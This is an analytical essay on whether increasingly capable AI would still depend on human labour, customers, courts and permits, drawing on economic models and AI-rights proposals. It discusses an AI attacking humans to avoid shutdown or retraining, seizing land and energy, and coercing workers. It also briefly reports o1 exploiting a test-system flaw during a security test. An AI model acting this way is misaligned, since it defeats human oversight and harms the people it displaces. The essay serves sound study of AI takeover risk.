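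METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) estimated that Anthropic was improving its models about twice as fast as before, with a range of roughly 1.3 to 3 times, and attributed most of the acceleration to AI. In *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027*, Mowshowitz (2026) stresses that METR saw no bottleneck that would stop further acceleration, but readers can't check this because Anthropic redacted the analysis of bottlenecks.

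Cotra (2026), in *AI is dramatically accelerating AI research right now*, calculates that a doubling of overall progress implies a much larger gain for each researcher. Capability comes from computing power as well as better methods, so for progress to double, better methods must arrive two to three times as fast. Finding them takes experiments as well as labour. If the two matter about equally, effective labour must grow by the square of that speedup, or four to nine times. Good ideas also get harder to find as researchers use up the easy ones, which brings her rough estimate to tenfold. Anthropic's staff informally estimate their own gain at about twelvefold.

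A tenfold gain for people who use AI doesn't measure what AI would achieve without them. In her post on the three milestones, Cotra guessed that if no humans could do AI research, teams of agents would get stuck and progress would halt within weeks. But she would not have been wholly surprised to learn that the agents had already reached adequacy.

People still contribute mainly judgement. According to OpenAI's *Research acceleration* (2026), people set the company's research priorities, judge which results to pursue, and decide whether to scale, pause or deploy a system. In one Anthropic project, AI agents studied whether a weak model can reliably supervise a stronger one. They closed 97% of the gap between the weak supervisor's performance and the strong model's best, while two human researchers closed 23% in about a week. The agents designed every experiment, but people had chosen the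 problem and written the scoring rules. The result did not transfer cleanly to full-size models.

Models are getting better at judgement too. Anthropic collected 129 moments at which a researcher had taken a wrong turn and asked its models what they would have done next. Its best model of November 2025 made the better choice 51% of the time, and its best model of April 2026 did 64% of the time. Because Anthropic picked only moments when the human had erred, the rise is more informative than either score. But when the research group Epoch AI gave six leading models real tasks from its own work in November 2026, none met its standard for an employee, according to its *Our latest work*.

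OpenAI aims to have an automated AI researcher by March 2028. Daniel Kokotajlo of the AI Futures Project, a forecasting group, moved his median date for when an AI company would rather lay off all its software engineers than stop using AI for their work from late 2029 to mid-2028. This milestone is a form of parity between AI and the engineers, so a company could pass it while the engineers still contributed a great deal.

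Staff have already used their power to withhold this labour, though to reinstate a chief executive rather than to slow AI. When OpenAI's board dismissed Sam Altman in November 2023, more than 700 of about 770 employees threatened to leave, and he was back within days. The threat worked because nearly everyone joined in and the company could not have replaced them. Calls to slow AI down have had less effect so far. Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, made one in September 2026. Chan and Huamani (2026), in *Anthropic is rapidly accelerating AI development amid slowdown calls*, noted that it came while METR was studying the company's acceleration. As AI takes over more of the research, fewer people will hold this power, and AI companies will find it easier to do without any of them.

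### Chips, power and repair

AI that could do all its own research would still run on hardware that wears out. To replace and expand that hardware, according to Cotra's January 2026 post on Planned Obsolescence, it would have to mine very pure quartz, turn it into silicon wafers, etch the wafers into chips, and build data centers for the chips and power stations to run them. Even to survive for more than a few years without growing, AI would therefore need most of these industries, though on a smaller scale.

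Chips are the closest thing to a chokepoint. In *How Long Until AI Doesn't Need Humans?*, a debate with the technology journalist Timothy B. Lee, Cotra describes the Taiwanese manufacturer TSMC as the bottleneck even for companies that design their own chips. Demand for AI chips still exceeded supply in November 2026, according to Epoch AI. In October 2022 the United States restricted sales of advanced AI chips to China, which shows that suppliers can withhold them, but the restrictions targeted a rival state, and American companies kept buying.

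Much of what chip workers know is not in textbooks. Lee thinks that if everyone in the semiconductor industry disappeared, the rest of humanity might need decades to restart the factories, even with the machines and manuals left behind. His reason is that thousands of specialists know which settings keep a particular machine from failing. Cotra replies that companies can profit by training AI on this knowledge, and that a sufficiently capable AI could read the manuals, do the job badly at first and learn by trial and error. Lee is unsure how large the profit would be, because he expects factories have already automated most routine tasks.

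Robots are much further behind than software. Cotra puts production of humanoid robots in the thousands or tens of thousands and agrees that they are not yet very useful. She thinks their main weakness is their brains, which would improve along with other AI. Lee thinks their bodies are also far from good enough. Human hands sense touch and control force very finely, and a human body can work for decades, whereas a robot whose elbow motor fails every week isn't worth buying. Six years before the debate, he wrote that sidewalk delivery robots seemed about to spread everywhere. The company he visited has grown a lot since, but the robots are still not everywhere. Denain and Rivière (2026) point out in *How Fast Could Robot Production Scale Up?* that even with good designs, factories have to make robots one at a time, whereas anyone with a computer can copy software.

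Lee expects companies to automate 95% to 99% of many jobs with specialised machines and hire people for the rest. If a mine in Chile supplies something essential and its machines cannot do the last 1% of the work, somebody has to be there to do it. He adds up such cases across mines, forests, telephone poles and crawl spaces and concludes that far more than a few thousand people would be needed. As in the farming example, almost complete automation can leave θ close to zero if the remaining human tasks are essential. Cotra guesses that today's AI needs tens of millions of people to sustain it. She would like somebody to map the whole supply chain and track how that number falls.

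People who repair AI systems can choose which ones to repair. Lo and Zhao (2026), in *The Coevolution and Coexistence of Humans and AI*, model lines of AI that share the same software and hardware and can therefore all fail at once. If people restore the systems that have helped them and leave the others broken, helpful lines do better in the long run, even though helping uses up resources in normal times. This works only if people can identify helpful systems accurately enough and AI isn't too good at repairing itself. People might also stop checking which systems are helpful, because checking takes effort and they benefit even if others do it. In the model, AI that can't restore itself can't drive human numbers to zero, even if it isn't helpful enough to keep them growing. Fewer people would mean fewer repairs, so the AI would shrink too and do less harm.

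### When AI could run its own hardware

Cotra calls AI self-sufficient if it could keep making copies of itself indefinitely even if every person died. In January 2026 she thought AI would more likely than not reach this point within ten years, and possibly within five. Lee's median estimate is 50 years, with less than a 10% chance that it happens within 20 years and a 10% or 20% chance that it never does.

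Forecasters disagree mainly about how long it would take to automate physical work once AI was clever enough. In Cotra's sequence, AI reaches adequacy in research very soon, parity a couple of years later and supremacy within another year. The resulting systems could learn physical skills from far less data than today's, and the main remaining task would be to build and deploy robots. Lee expects 10 to 20 years between a robot that matches a human body and the hundreds of millions of cheap, repairable ones that would replace people. 80,000 Hours' *How AI-driven feedback loops could make things very crazy, very fast* allows 5 to 20 years for feedback loops beyond software, compared with months for software alone.

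The evidence from Anthropic supports the first part of Cotra's sequence. There is no comparable evidence for the second part, and Lee's examples of delivery robots and driverless taxis count against a fast rollout. Those examples are weaker evidence if AI speeds up the engineering, which it wasn't doing when the companies behind them started. Cotra also thinks a superintelligent AI might skip humanoid robots and develop tiny self-replicating machines based on biology. Lee doubts this would be quick, but neither can rule it out.

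### Work without willing workers

AI can need people's work without needing their consent. Cotra asks Lee about a future in which people with no special skills wear cameras and earpieces and an AI tells them what to do. Lee thinks this could be possible a decade or more before robots can do everything. He thinks it would take tens of millions of people, and he hopes they would refuse.

They might not be able to refuse, however. Cotra suggests in Planned Obsolescence that AI might take control of the world and keep it while still depending on people for essential physical tasks. In *Slavery and Supervision in Comparative Perspective* (1984), the economic historian Stefano Fenoaltea argued that force suits jobs that mainly take effort, but not jobs that take care and skill. An engineer who alone knows how to keep a machine running can do the job badly without anyone noticing, but a worker who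 only follows instructions from the earpiece knows nothing that the AI doesn't. Human leverage could therefore shrink as AI acquired the expertise, even if it still needed as many people as before.

People's leverage depends partly on how many of them AI needs. Tens of millions of workers spread over every continent are hard to guard, and some of them could damage power lines or mines. If AI needed only a few hundred or a few thousand people, it could coerce them or find enough who were willing to work for it. Humanity as a whole would then have lost most of its leverage from labour, even though AI still could not survive without people.

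### Customers

Customers matter because their money pays for the computing. Todd, in *Are the last 3 months the start of an AI acceleration?*, calculates that the combined revenue of the leading AI companies, excluding Google's Gemini, grew 3.2 times in 2024 and 4.7 times in 2025, and was growing at a yearly rate of 8 times when he wrote in 2026. Customers could stop paying, but these figures show that they are spending much more. Those who switch from one AI company to another are still funding AI. If customers hesitate, investors can cover the bills for a while, but they do so because they expect sales later.

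AI agents that buy and sell have not changed this. An agent that orders office supplies spends its owner's money, and since AI has no legal right to own anything, whatever it earns belongs to the owner. Agents were also still limited as traders in January 2026, when Cotra mentioned that Claude Opus 4.5 could not yet run a profitable vending machine.

AIs could sustain an economy by trading with each other, without people to buy the final product, because a buyer only has to want something and have something to offer for it. An automated mine could sell quartz to an automated chip factory, which could sell chips to a data centre, which could offer designs for better mining robots in exchange. All of the output would go into making the system bigger. Cotra's self-sufficient AI is an economy of this kind, since by definition it carries on after all its human customers have died.

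AI's need for customers depends on its need for labour and materials. AI companies want customers' dollars because chip workers, electricians and landowners accept them, and those people accept dollars because they can buy things from one another. If machines did all the work but people still owned the land and the power stations, AI would still have to pay the owners or take their property. Customers would then matter only if they owned such things. Until then, customers have real leverage, but it is hard to use because each of them is easy to replace.

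### Courts and private enforcement

A company that owns a data centre relies on the state to keep other people out, make suppliers honour their contracts, and recognise that the company can own property. A government could refuse any of this. It could dissolve the company, freeze its accounts or send police to switch off the machines. At present this gives the government leverage over the owners. Mohseni notes that Salib and Goldstein would extend that leverage to AI itself by giving AI systems the right to make contracts and hold property. An AI that owned property would have something to lose in court, and it would depend on human courts for as long as they were the best way to protect that property.

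Traders have often managed without courts, as the German towns did when they disciplined Bremen. A program on a blockchain, a shared record that no single party controls, can also hold a payment and release it when a set condition occurs, without a judge. AIs might trust one another more easily than people do if they could inspect each other's code, and copies of one model with the same goals might hardly need contracts.

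These methods work best for digital goods and for parties who will deal with each other again. A program can move a digital coin, but it cannot evict a trespasser from a solar farm or reliably tell whether a shipment of copper was pure. AIs could therefore stop using courts to enforce deals among themselves while still relying on the state for title to land, buildings and machines. To do without title, they would need to guard this property themselves, and AIs able to guard it would also have less reason to fear the police.

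### Permission to build

On 3 November 2026 Americans showed that they could withhold permission as well as labour or money. Voters in 10 states decided 41 local measures to restrict the construction of data centres (Political Wire, *Voters Rebuff Data Centers in Nearly Every Ballot Measure*, 2026), and the industry lost 40 of them (Stanciuc, *Data centres lost 40 of 41 US ballot votes*, 2026). The measures included outright bans and temporary halts (Williams, *Voters Reject Data Centers In 40 Of 41 Ballot Measures*, 2026).

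Voters who opposed data centres were mostly thinking about their own towns. Betz (2026), in *Data centers were on the ballot, and voters sent unmistakable message*, cites electricity costs, land use and local control. Mahoney (2026), in *Revolting Against Data Centers, Voters in Nearly 40 Towns Reject Projects*, adds pollution, which Black environmental organisers had been fighting for years. A dispute over bills can give people leverage even if they have no view about superintelligence, but they may also settle for cheaper power or a new school.

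A refusal by one town, like a boycott by one merchant, is weak because the builder can try the next town. Forty refusals on one day make it harder to find a site, but they fall far short of a nationwide refusal, let alone a worldwide one. Action by a whole state would be harder to avoid. Ruddock (2026), in *Data Centers Were on the Ballot Across the US, and They Lost*, reports that Gina Hinojosa, who won the election for governor of Texas, had called for a moratorium until the legislature could pass restrictions. James Talarico, who won a Senate seat there, wants to end the state's sales tax exemption for data centres, an exemption that one research group expects to cost nearly $3.3 billion. But a state or national legislature can also take away towns' power to refuse.

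The measures restricted new construction, so they could slow AI's growth but did not threaten its survival. Existing data centres could keep running and training better models, even in the towns that had just voted against new ones. Builders accept such votes only because officials would otherwise stop the work. The need for permission therefore restrains AI only as far as the state can enforce a refusal, and would do little to restrain AI that could protect its own building sites.

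## Whether AI would trade with humans, take from them or leave them alone

AI that no longer needed human workers, courts or permission might still buy people's labour and land if that was cheaper than the alternatives. It might also take what people had, or ignore them. Optimists put most of their hope in trade, because trade can benefit even a party that is better at everything than its trading partner.

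### Why the better producer still gains

A producer has a comparative advantage in a good if it gives up less of other goods to make that good than a trading partner would. In *The Sun is big, but superintelligences will not spare Earth a little sunlight*, the AI theorist Yudkowsky (2024) gives an example with two countries that works equally well with an AI and a group of humans. The AI needs 6 hours to make 10 hot dogs and 4 hours to make 15 buns, while the humans need 10 hours for either batch. Each side wants 30 hot dogs and 30 buns.

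| | Hours the AI works | Hours the humans work |
|---|---|---|
| Each side makes everything itself | 26 | 50 |
| The AI makes 60 buns and 15 hot dogs, the humans make 45 hot dogs, and they swap 30 buns for 15 hot dogs | 25 | 45 |

Both sides eat the same as before and work less, although the AI is faster at both tasks. In the time the AI takes to make one hot dog, it could make 2.25 buns. In the time the humans take to make one, they could make only 1.5 buns, so they give up less by making hot dogs. Any exchange rate between 1.5 and 2.25 buns per hot dog benefits both sides, and here they trade at 2. If the AI became a hundred times faster at both tasks, it would still give up 2.25 buns for each hot dog it made, so both sides would still gain from trade.

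### Smith's case for human jobs

The economics writer Smith (2024) argued in *Plentiful, high-paying jobs in the age of AI* that most people might keep well-paid jobs even if AI were better than them at everything, because computing power will always be limited. In Smith's example, a unit of computing produces $1,000 of value by acting as a doctor for an hour, and a human doctor produces $200. But the same computing could produce $2,000 by doing electrical engineering, so using it on the patient wastes $1,000. The AI should do the engineering and leave the patient to the human doctor. The doctor might also be paid well, because customers in an economy that AI had made enormously rich would hardly notice a $2,000 bill.

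Readers objected that computing would become too cheap for this to matter. Smith replied that a richer society also finds more valuable things for AI to do. As long as somebody has to choose where to use AI, using it for one thing means giving up another use.

The argument works because AI is limited by computing, which people can live without. But AI and people both use energy and land. Smith accepts that if making more computing took only more energy, it could be profitable to starve people to run more AI. Milder versions of this have happened in markets before. Agribusiness takes most of the water in the Colorado River, which sometimes leaves nearby households short, and cash crops may have worsened a famine that killed millions in India in the late 1800s.

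Smith doubts that AI will reach that point. The cost of a chip factory doubles about every four years while energy prices have changed little, which suggests that something other than energy limits the supply of computing. If lives are at stake, he also expects governments to tax the owners of AI or cap the resources it uses. When he reposted the essay in 2026, he added that it could be read as an argument for limits on data centres.

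Neither reason is very reassuring if AI no longer needs human cooperation. AI that could run the whole supply chain for chips would not have to wait for human specialists, and its remaining limits would include energy, land and materials, which people need too. A cap on data centres protects people only while a government can enforce it. Smith also assumes that humans own the AI and receive its profits, though he worries that this could change.

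### What happened to horses

The hot dog example compares trade with having no dealings, but leaves out theft. Trade saves the AI one hour in 26. Suppose the humans' land could power machines that did two hours of the AI's work. The AI would then gain more by taking the land than by trading, provided seizing it took less than an hour's work. Yudkowsky applies the same reasoning to Europeans in the Americas, who could not necessarily make more from Native Americans' labour than from their land.

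The theorem also does not guarantee that people can live on what they earn. As *Why I'm Worried About Job Loss + Thoughts on Comparative Advantage* points out, people could keep a comparative advantage in a few remaining tasks but earn a fraction of today's wages. Horses are the standard example. They were as strong after motor vehicles arrived as before, and pulling things was still what they did best, but Smith notes that their numbers fell steeply.

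Some invented figures for an American farm show how this can happen. A horse ploughs 100 acres a year. Without it, the farmer would have to pay labourers $2 an acre to dig by hand, so the horse's work is worth $200. Its feed, stable and care cost $100. Then a neighbour offers to plough with a tractor for 60 cents an acre, which means the horse's work is now worth at most $60. It might still make sense to use the horse on small fields and the tractor on large ones, but the farmer would lose at least $40 a year by keeping the horse, and so sells it for slaughter.

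The horse would have survived if its upkeep had fallen to $50. Upkeep can also rise if somebody else finds a better use for the hayfield. Smith says that feed became cheaper while horses were disappearing, but city land for stables and the human time needed to care for horses became scarce.

An important difference between people and horses is that people can own land. If a horse had held an enforceable title to its pasture, it could have rented the land to a wheat farmer and lived on the income.

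### Wages when AI can do every task

*Scenarios for the Transition to AGI* (Korinek and Suh, 2024) models how automation affects wages by dividing all work into small tasks, where a shortage of any one holds back the rest. In the model, automating some tasks raises wages as long as people are scarce for the tasks that still need them. Eventually so few of those tasks are left that some people have to compete with machines for the others, and everyone's wage falls to what the machines earn.

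In one of Korinek and Suh's illustrations, the economy has ten times as much capital as labour. Wages climb steeply until machines can do about 80% of tasks, so workers would get little warning of the fall that follows. Wages start to drop when machines can do about 83% of tasks. By 91% they have fallen by roughly 85% and reached their lowest point, though people still have tasks that no machine can do. Output ends up eleven times as high as it was with no automation.

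In the same model, wages can instead rise forever if enough tasks stay too hard to automate. They can also keep rising if society reserves enough jobs for people, such as judge and priest, though somebody would have to enforce this. The outlook for wages is worse if a resource such as minerals is in fixed supply.

Restrepo (2025), in *We Won't be Missed*, finds that once AI can do all work, a person earns at most the cost of the computing needed to do the same work. If that computing cost $30,000 a year, the person could earn at most $30,000. People might keep some work that economic growth doesn't depend on, such as live performance, but they would earn less than the computing cost, since otherwise automating the work would be cheaper.

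Restrepo nevertheless argues that total wages would be at least as high as before AI. A group of workers could always set up a zone without AI and produce what they used to, so their work in the wider economy must be worth at least that much. The argument fails if the zone also needs land or energy, because it would have to compete with AI for them. Restrepo replies that AI would help expand the supply of such resources, and that wages and rents together would still rise. But only landowners would benefit from the rents, and only while they can keep their land.

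The two results are more similar than they appear. Restrepo compares against an economy with no computing, and Korinek and Suh likewise find that wages end up where they would have been with no automation. Workers today already benefit from machines, so their wages could fall below what they earned before AI and still be higher than they would be without machines.

Smith expects the value of AI's time to rise without limit, but in Restrepo's basic model the value of a unit of computing settles at a constant, and so do wages. In a second version, AI also does scientific research, and the resulting technology makes both computing and people more productive. Wages can then keep rising, but more slowly than output.

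In both versions, labour's share of income falls towards zero. Restrepo cites estimates that a human brain performs up to 10^18 operations a second and that computing could eventually reach 10^54. Ten billion people would supply at most 10^28, or one part in 10^26 of that computing power.

Whether AI is restrained depends more on what it would lose without these workers than on what they earn. Restrepo explains why AI, unlike in the hot dog example, would eventually take over every essential task. AI's part of the economy would keep growing while the human part stayed the same size, so the human part would limit total growth until AI took it over too. In the simplest case, total output is then a constant multiplied by the sum of the computing available and the computing that human work saves. If everybody stopped working, output would fall by exactly their wages, and the owners of the computing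 would earn the same as before.

People could have jobs, decent pay and a comparative advantage even if AI did not depend on them at all. An AI with enough bargaining power might underpay its human workers and keep the difference, which it would lose if they stopped working. But it could never lose more than the cost of replacing them, and that cost becomes a tiny fraction of its total output.

### From one attack to many contracts

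Salib and Goldstein offer the most detailed account of how trade could keep peace between humans and AI. They start from current law, which treats an AI as property. An owner who discovers that an AI has the wrong goals will want to shut it down or retrain it, and the AI will do better if it can prevent this. Each side can either attack (try to stop the other permanently) or ignore the other and pursue its own goals.

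| | AI attacks | AI ignores humans |
|---|---|---|
| **Humans attack** | 1,000 each | Humans 5,000, AI 0 |
| **Humans ignore AI** | Humans 0, AI 5,000 | 3,000 each |

This is a prisoner's dilemma. Each side does better by attacking, whatever the other does, so both attack and each gets a third of what it would have had if neither had attacked.

Some obvious ways to prevent a fight between humans and AI would fail. Threatening the AI with punishment would not deter it any further if it already expects to be shut down. A contract not to fight would be unenforceable, because the winner of a fight would leave no court in which the loser could sue. Humans would lose about as much from giving the AI a right not to be switched off as the AI would gain, so it would have little reason to trust them to honour that right.

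Salib and Goldstein propose giving AIs the right to make contracts, own property and sue for damage. An ordinary sale is also a small-scale prisoner's dilemma. If both sides keep the agreement, each gets a payoff of 3, but a buyer who takes the goods without paying gets 5 and leaves the seller with 0. Once a court can order compensation, a buyer who cheats gets only 2, so both sides keep the agreement. The other two rights make the contracts worth having. If an AI couldn't own property, its owner could confiscate whatever it earned. If it couldn't sue, people could threaten to damage it unless it accepted their terms.

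Destroying the other side could win 5,000, but only once. The two sides can keep trading for a gain of 3 each per sale, and after 1,667 sales each has earned 5,001, more than it could have won by attacking.

This calculation ignores impatience. Salib and Goldstein say that including it would generally just mean that more sales were needed, but for a sufficiently impatient party no number of sales would be enough. An endless series of sales is worth 3/(1 − d), where d is lower for a more impatient party, as before. This exceeds 5,000 only if d is above 0.9994, and at d = 0.9 it is only 30. The total is higher when trade is more frequent. For a party that values a gain next year 5% less than a gain today, one sale a day is worth about 21,000 in total and one a week about 3,000. The payoffs are schematic, as Salib and Goldstein acknowledge, but the volume of trade has to be large compared with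 what there is to seize.

Even when both sides would gain more from trade than from victory, each should still attack if it expects the other to. Salib and Goldstein think that granting AIs the rights would help prevent this by showing that humans intended to cooperate.

They also cite evidence that trade reduces violence among people. Indian cities with a history of trade between Hindus and Muslims have less religious conflict today, and Israelis who had the chance to trade Israeli and Palestinian shares in an experiment became more likely to vote for peace. In both cases each side still had something the other could use, so this is weaker evidence about what happens when one side has nothing useful left to sell.

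Humans can also do badly under a peaceful deal. Salib and Goldstein describe a war that would destroy a fifth of all resources and that either side has an even chance of winning. Each side expects 40% from fighting, so both prefer any split that gives each of them more than 40%. Now suppose that the AI has a 95% chance of winning and that the war would destroy only 2%. The AI expects 93% from fighting, so humans can get at most about 7% from a peaceful deal. If they need a tenth of all resources to match the pre-AI baseline, as in the earlier example, any such deal leaves them worse off than before AI.

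Salib and Goldstein specify when their proposal stops working. People can sell land and materials to AI only until AI has bought whatever it values more than they do. After that, peace depends on human labour. They imagine an AI that wants to find as many prime numbers as possible. If it is short of chips, it may hire people, who do not use up chips, to look after its servers and pay them with vaccine formulas. If it is short of energy, as in Smith's exception, each worker uses up what it needs most, so it would do better to seize the power supply and "let humans starve in the dark".

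Salib and Goldstein suggest that a powerful AI would probably ease energy shortages, for instance by developing fusion reactors. But an AI that wanted to find ever more prime numbers and could use energy to make chips would keep making chips until energy was short again.

They set aside high-power AIs because rights would make no difference to those: "We are dead either way." They think an AI would belong in this group only if it could win a war while losing almost nothing, before people could even destroy their own resources to spite it, or if it had no meaningful limit on its time, energy and computing. Restrepo's result suggests that the benefits of trade could run out at a much lower level of power. Even an AI that has limited computing and jobs it would give to people can lose almost nothing if they stop working. Only the losses it would suffer in a war would then deter it.

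### Would AI leave people alone?

According to Mohseni, Matthew Barnett argued in 2024 that an AI that no longer needs humans also has less reason to harm them.

This seems right for some kinds of harm. Russian landowners wanted serfs because they wanted the crops, and an AI with no use for human labour would have no reason to force people to work. In Salib and Goldstein's model, the AI attacks mainly because humans could shut it down, so an AI that humans could no longer shut down would not need to strike first.

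But people also use things that an AI might want. Yudkowsky argued that a superintelligent AI could lose very little by sparing Earth and still have no reason to do so, in response to the claim that it would leave Earth alone because the solar system is so large. Earth receives about 4.5 ten-billionths of the Sun's light, so an AI that captured all the rest would give up only that fraction of the sunlight by letting Earth keep its share. The same fraction of Bernard Arnault's $170 billion fortune is about $77, but Arnault does not give $77 to everyone who wants it. Nor would he pay a stranger $77 for a biscuit, even one he valued at more than that, if he could buy another for less.

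An AI that did care about people could keep them alive with a small fraction of the sunlight that reaches Earth. A human body runs on about 100 watts, so eight billion people need about 800 gigawatts. Fear could also protect people, if avoiding the damage they could do was worth more to the AI than Earth's sunlight. In both cases, the AI would compare what it could do with that sunlight against how much it cares about people or what they could destroy, and its total wealth would not affect the comparison.

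Barnett's argument would be stronger if AIs had modest wants. Yudkowsky gives several reasons to doubt that they would. If a company's AI escaped to the woods with one solar panel and bothered nobody, the company would count that as a failure and build another AI. Training on hard problems also rewards persistence. During a 2024 security test, OpenAI's model o1 found that the program it was supposed to break into had failed to start. It exploited a flaw in the test system to start the program itself and make it output the answer.

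That shows persistence at a task, but a system could persistently pursue a small goal without wanting unlimited resources. If there are many AIs, though, just one with open-ended goals could take whatever resources those with modest goals left unclaimed.

Long before any AI could surround the Sun, its mines, power stations and data centres would be on Earth. Farmland and electricity would then be a large share of the resources it could reach, so leaving people alone would mean giving up much more than a few ten-billionths of its income.

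AI could get land, energy and materials without using force. Mohseni counts losing them in competition with AI among the ways people could fall below the pre-AI baseline. For example, a field might produce $1,000 of wheat a year but earn $5,000 if an AI covered it with solar panels, so the owner leases it to the AI. If enough owners do the same, bread becomes more expensive, and someone whose wage cannot rise above the price of computing can afford less of it. None of this breaks a law or a contract, and any court would uphold the leases.

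Outbidding would first hurt people who own nothing but their ability to work. The field's owner would live on the rent and could be far richer than any wheat farmer. The rent would keep coming as long as the AI paying it had some reason to treat the field as the owner's.

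## Whether AIs would protect human property to protect their own

An AI that owned fields might keep paying rent on a human's field to protect its own property. If it took the land, other AIs might conclude that no owner was safe, and its own titles would be worth less. This reply to the argument about dependence goes further than the appeal to trade because it doesn't require humans to be useful. They could be rentiers, living on income from property rather than work, and they would be safe as long as AIs needed property rights to deal with one another.

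### Hanson's retirees

Hanson made the case in 2009 on his blog, Overcoming Bias. He compared living among far more capable machines to choosing a country to retire in. Retirees have few skills to sell, so they don't much mind whether the locals value them. They want company they like, low prices and little danger of robbery. Hanson concluded that people should worry less about giving machines the right values and more about sharing a law with them. He thought that if the machines kept the peace with humans under the same law they used among themselves, human savings would buy a comfortable but not central place in a very rich world.

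Commenters objected that the machines might simply exterminate everyone. Hanson replied in *Let's Not Kill All The Lawyers* that working people could already kill retirees and share out their savings. Sympathy is part of the reason they don't, but he thought self-interest was too. Organising a majority for such an attack takes a lot of effort, so the victims would have to own enough to make it worthwhile. A successful attack would also make the next one easier to organise, and everyone in the majority would have to wonder which small group would be next.

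Hanson thought this fear protects groups better when they are mixed in with everyone else. Members of such a group hear early about plots against them and can retaliate or suggest other victims, and losing them disrupts many other people's business. In a 1994 essay on uploads, computer copies of human minds, he pointed out that short people do not rise up against tall people, some of whom are their best friends. Neighbouring nations, ethnic minorities and slaves have fought much more often. He therefore advised letting uploads work, lend and trade through ordinary institutions, and warned against treating them as property. His forecast for robots similarly depends on them staying integrated and gaining power gradually, respecting the shared law at each step.

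### What other owners would fear

The fullest version of the argument comes from Guive Assadi, chief of staff at Mechanize, a company that sells training environments to AI labs. Assadi, in *The case for AI property rights*, proposes letting AIs earn wages, hold property and make contracts. He would give these rights only to AIs with fairly consistent goals, which he thinks the models of early 2026 lacked. Salib and Goldstein propose similar rights, but they rely on AIs wanting to hire people. Assadi's argument would still apply if human labour were worthless:

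1. Agents in a complex economy work and invest because they expect to keep what they earn.
2. They expect this because each of them expects the others to respect ownership. Property is a focal point, a solution people settle on because they expect everyone else to settle on it, like driving on one side of the road.
3. If AIs seized everything humans owned, every other owner would learn that a strong enough group can rob a weaker one, and would fear being next.
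4. Frightened owners would work and invest less, so even an AI that kept its property would find less to buy with it.
5. An AI with property of its own would therefore lose more from the seizure than it gained.

This argument doesn't depend on AIs liking humans. Assadi also denies that respect for property is part of human nature. Hunter-gatherers generally have little property, and a band might mock, expel or even kill a skilled hunter who refused to share. If people adopted property to solve a coordination problem, AIs with the same problem could adopt it for the same reason.

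Assadi's main example is Alaska, which has roughly $1 trillion in wealth, excluding federal property. The other 49 states could amend the constitution to strip Alaskans of their rights, and they would easily win a war. But $1 trillion shared among some 340 million people is only about $3,000 each, and taking it would make every American's house and savings less secure. Assadi thinks this fear restrains the other states more than affection for Alaskans does. The example can't show which motive is stronger, because both favor leaving Alaskans alone. Daniel Filan, who interviewed Assadi for episode 48 of AXRP, a podcast on AI risk, added that Alaskans would put up a fight and that other Americans can easily imagine being in their place.

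Assadi also points to War Communism, the Bolshevik policy of 1918 to 1921. The government nationalised industry without compensation, requisitioned crops from peasants and abolished private trade. According to the figures Assadi gave on AXRP, industrial output fell by 80%, urban wages by about two-thirds and the grain harvest by 40%, and Moscow and Petrograd lost almost 60% of their people. Russia was also fighting a civil war, so seizures of property account for only part of this collapse. And because the Bolsheviks were taking from the people who grew the food and ran the factories, the collapse is good evidence that seizing producers' property is ruinous, but much weaker evidence that the same would be true for people who produce nothing.

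The less humans own, the smaller the risk needed to deter AIs from seizing it. Suppose humans own a tenth of all property. If AIs seized it and divided it in proportion to what they already had, each would own about 11% more. The seizure would still be a mistake if it gave each AI more than a 10% chance of losing everything soon afterwards, or if lost confidence cut the income from all property by more than 10%. If humans owned only 1%, more than a 1% chance of losing everything would be enough. This fits Hanson's remark that the victims must own enough to make the attack worthwhile.

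A danger deters an AI less the further away it is. An AI that values each year's income at 90% of the previous year's, as in the earlier examples, would be deterred by a danger ten years away only if the chance of losing everything exceeded 29%. If the danger were twenty years away, the chance would have to exceed 82%.

### AIs that expect to become obsolete

Filan's main objection is that productive owners are easy to tell from unproductive ones. Property rights help an economy because they encourage owners to be productive. AIs could take property from humans, who would be unproductive, and leave productive AIs' property alone. Those AIs would then have no reason to fear losing their property or to work less.

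Assadi replied by imagining three ranks of AI, A, B and C, with A the weakest and C the best. All of them have work, but better models will eventually replace the A AIs, which will then be in the same position as humans, with whatever they have saved and nothing to sell. If they had helped to establish that others may rob the useless, they could then be robbed too, so they have a reason to defend human property while they still have influence. The B AIs can expect to be replaced later as well.

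This argument works only if AIs become obsolete. Filan suggested that designers might make AIs easy to upgrade, so that an AI could keep up instead of retiring, and that progress might one day reach a limit. Assadi answered that if AIs can be upgraded indefinitely, perhaps humans can too. That is a real possibility, but human brains did not evolve to be easy to upgrade, and humans would have to keep pace with machines designed for it. Assadi also thought that changing fashions could put even a technically perfect AI out of work. This seems weak, since a perfect AI could presumably learn the new fashion.

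Assadi and Filan discussed a case in which some C AIs never become obsolete. These do 60% of the work, lesser AIs do 40% and humans do none. Assadi thinks the C AIs might still leave humans alone, because the lesser AIs would see an attack on humans as a warning and might strike or demand higher pay. Filan pointed out that the C AIs could instead seize the lesser AIs' computers and run more copies of themselves on them. Assadi replied that AIs under threat could wreck their own computers first, and that small, cheap models may always be better suited to simple, repetitive work. The C AIs in this case still need cooperation, but from the lesser AIs. Humans are safe only while the lesser AIs treat an attack on human property as an early warning of danger to their own.

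An AI that fears obsolescence has this reason to spare humans only if it believes that doing so will make its successors more likely to spare it. If its successors will simply do whatever benefits them most, it gains nothing by setting an example. Filan compared this with how people treat pigs. People could stop killing pigs in the hope that AI would later treat humans better, but few have. Assadi answered that most people have never thought about it, that animals do not follow any rule against killing, and that AIs will know from the start that better AIs are coming. People who work on AI risk have thought about it, but Filan's impression is that most of them are not vegetarian either.

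### Where the taking would stop

AIs that own property will fear that theirs will be taken next only if they cannot tell where the taking will end. In *Won't AIs need the rule of law?*, part of the online supplement to their 2025 book *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*, Yudkowsky and Nate Soares argue that AIs could take from humans without taking from each other. A person who sees a farmer take eggs from a hen doesn't conclude that the farmer is a thief. Two AIs could likewise agree to leave each other's things alone without also agreeing that most of Earth belongs to humans. Yudkowsky and Soares also imagine a city whose laws give mice most of the property and all the big decisions. They don't claim to know how or when this arrangement would end, but they say the humans in the city would end up with nearly all the power.

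They also doubt that AIs would need to judge one another by their treatment of humans, because AIs might inspect each other's minds, redesign themselves so that others could see they were honest, or jointly build a third AI to represent them both. Assadi doubts that these methods would replace reputation altogether, because neural networks are opaque even to themselves and one party could hide a flaw in a jointly built enforcer. Nobody has built any of these devices for advanced AI, so it is still unclear how far an AI would have to rely on precedent.

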